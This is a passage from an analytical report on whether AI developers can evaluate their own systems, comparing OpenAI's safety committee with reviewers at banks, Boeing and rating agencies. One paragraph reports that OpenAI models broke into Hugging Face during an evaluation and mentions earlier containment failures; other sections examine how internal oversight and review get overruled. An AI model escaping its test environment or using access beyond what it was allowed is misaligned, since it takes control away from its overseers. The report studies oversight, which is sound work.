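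This sworn testimony is evidence that such committees do more than approve what managers put in front of them. But it comes from the committee's own chair, and the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The length matters because a company may accept a two-day delay but resist a two-month one.

The committee also depends heavily on the company. Its members work part-time, and the advocacy group found no public evidence that they have their own staff to oversee the company. Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's board. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed to have at least one more director who sits only on the nonprofit's board within a year, but had not named one by September 2026.

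A committee like this can act only on problems it is told about. On June 27, weeks before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an evaluation, staff linked suspicious activity to that evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The company has not disclosed whether the committee knew about the earlier containment failures. If it didn't, its power to halt a release didn't help, because engineers made the important decisions during testing.

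### The October 2026 dismissals

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

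The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, but that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. AI companies have secrets worth protecting, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while doing useful safety work. To judge the case, an outsider would need the text of the policy, the messages in question and some idea of how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar material. Without that evidence, neither the dismissals nor OpenAI's denial establishes whether OpenAI punished people for raising concerns.

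Whoever is right, the case reveals a weakness in the arrangement, because the company under evaluation decided whether its own employees had spoken to the evaluator properly. Terms like those Anthropic gave METR, which let employees share confidential information, reduce this problem. A company could also have a board committee review any dismissal that involves contact with an outside evaluator. Otherwise even a justified dismissal may frighten colleagues, who can see that someone lost a job after talking to an evaluator but can't see the evidence.

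### Is self-evaluation bound to fail?

Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that developers who evaluate their own systems are "structurally incapable of ensuring safety". They give three reasons. Companies want to launch, so they design evaluations to confirm that a product is ready. Their testers are mostly adult technical professionals, who may not foresee how a child or a confused older person will use the product. Finally, testing happens before release, but many harms develop over months of use.

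Taken literally, the claim sets too high a standard, because outside evaluators can't ensure safety either. A more useful version is that self-evaluation will regularly miss or suppress serious problems. The cases above support only part of this, because insiders noticed the problem each time, but someone else had the power to ignore them, hurry them or press them to change their minds. U.S. Bank's investigators found that the alert limits were hiding suspicious transactions. One of JPMorgan's own measures projected a loss close to the real one. A Boeing reviewer judged that an aircraft did not comply, and OpenAI's testers sensed that something was off about GPT-4o before its release.

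The argument for separating duties is therefore stronger for decisions than for testing. Employees know their own detector best and can test it every day, so it would be wasteful to stop them. But the people who want to launch shouldn't decide what happens to the results.

Insiders did notice the problems in these cases, but that may be partly because noticing left records for investigators to find. If nobody in a company thinks to look for a problem, no memo or test result will show that the company missed it. This makes the second reason, about testers' backgrounds, hard to assess. That reason is also only partly an argument for outsiders, because an outside firm staffed by similar engineers might have similar blind spots, and a company could hire a child psychologist itself.

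The third reason, poor monitoring of AI systems in use, has little to do with independence. Williams and Scurrell report that fewer than half of organizations monitor the AI systems they have in use, and that only 9% of AI medical tools registered with the FDA have a plan for surveillance after release. An outsider who tests a model once before launch would not fix this serious gap. The developer is often better placed to do so because it has the data on how people use the product.

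They also cite aviation and financial auditing as precedents. They write that aviation rejects manufacturers' own assurances and requires independent certification, but the FAA has delegated much of that work to Boeing's own employees. This makes aviation a weaker example of independent review, though critics of self-evaluation can fairly cite Boeing's record in support of their conclusion. In finance, Enron's auditor and the agencies that rated CDOs show that a reviewer can be outside a company and still yield to it.

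### Comparing the cases

| Reviewer | Who could overrule or punish the reviewer | Who paid | Record of warnings and refusals | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan's model reviewers | The bank's managers | The bank | Logged breaches and noted flaws | Regulator received reports but did not follow them up |
| U.S. Bank's alert testers | The compliance chief and other managers | The bank | Test results and memos, but managers cut the caps from slides | Regulator asked, and staff concealed the caps |
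| Boeing's delegated reviewers | Boeing supervisors and FAA managers | Boeing | Incomplete, since managers did not always log concerns | FAA and an expert panel |
| CDO rating analysts | The agency's managers | Sellers of the CDOs | Model results and final ratings | Researchers, years later |
| Federal bank examiners | Their own agency, not the bank | A federal agency | Ratings on file | State examiners at the next inspection |
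| Gujarat's auditors under the new rules | The organizers, not the plant | A central fund | Every reading | Surprise rechecks of 20% of readings |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Unclear; on paper it can halt a release | OpenAI | Two formal requests, reasons unpublished | None in public |

In the first four rows, the people under review or their managers paid the reviewer. Neither the plants in Gujarat nor the banks that federal examiners inspected could choose their reviewer or cut the reviewer's pay. This fits the theory, but many reviewers on a company's payroll do honest work. For example, the drug industry relies on manufacturers' own quality control staff.

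Keeping records did not protect anyone by itself. JPMorgan logged hundreds of breaches, and U.S. Bank's staff wrote down that the caps were causing them to miss cases. The records became useful only when people outside the company read them, as the Senate subcommittee, prosecutors, and Griffin and Tang did to reconstruct what had happened.

An outside regulator was not enough either. JPMorgan's regulator had the figures and didn't pursue them, and U.S. Bank's staff kept their regulator from seeing the caps. The people who did Gujarat's rechecks, by contrast, took their own measurements. The equivalent for a detector is an outsider who draws a random sample of raw exchanges and labels them again. If the outsider only reads a summary from the company, the company can keep problems out of it, as U.S. Bank's staff did with the caps.

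The power to overrule is harder to judge from the table, because someone can eventually overrule almost every reviewer. It seems to matter more whether that person gains from a launch and whether anyone else learns of the decision. Prosecutors described no sales target for U.S. Bank's compliance chief, but he had an understaffed department to defend. A risk officer at an AI company could be in the same position if the detector's weaknesses reflected badly on past decisions.

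Seven cases can't show which feature helped reviewers resist commercial pressure, since the features tend to occur together. Anyone filling in such a table also knows how each case ended, so they can easily find a weak safeguard wherever something went wrong.

### Failures make the news

A list of famous cases makes independent review look worse than it is, because Senate committees don't investigate trading units that lost nothing. If JPMorgan's reviewers had rejected the model in January 2012 and the unit had cut its bets, few people outside the bank would have heard of it.

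The number of published cases isn't enough to work out how often reviewers resist commercial pressure, because the shares of failures and successes that get published are unknown. Suppose reviewers face 1,000 serious disputes, hold firm in 950 and give way in 50. If investigators publish an account of one failure in 10 and one success in 1,000, readers will learn of five failures and about one success, and might conclude that reviewers usually give way. But the published record would look much the same if reviewers gave way in 500 disputes and investigators found and published only one failure in 100.

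Selection also hides failures, probably more of them for detectors than for banks. A loss of $6.2 billion eventually appears in a bank's accounts, but a missed violation may never be discovered. Companies also choose which successes to publicize. To its credit, Anthropic announced that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad at launch, but outsiders get no such announcement when managers weaken a safeguard in private.

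The statistical studies suffer less from this problem because they did not start from known failures. Griffin and Tang included CDOs regardless of how they performed, and Agarwal and colleagues compared examiners of the same banks. The Boeing surveys covered reviewers in general, though people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. These studies suggest that pressure is common, that reviewers' judgment can shift in favor of a party that pays them or would suffer from an unfavorable finding, and that this shift is smaller when reviewers are more distant from that party. They come from finance and aviation, so they don't show how common these effects are at AI companies.

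An AI company could produce that rate itself by publishing how many releases and detector changes its reviewers examined, and how many they approved, delayed or refused. Kolter's two formal delays would be much more impressive if the committee had reviewed five models than if it had reviewed 50.
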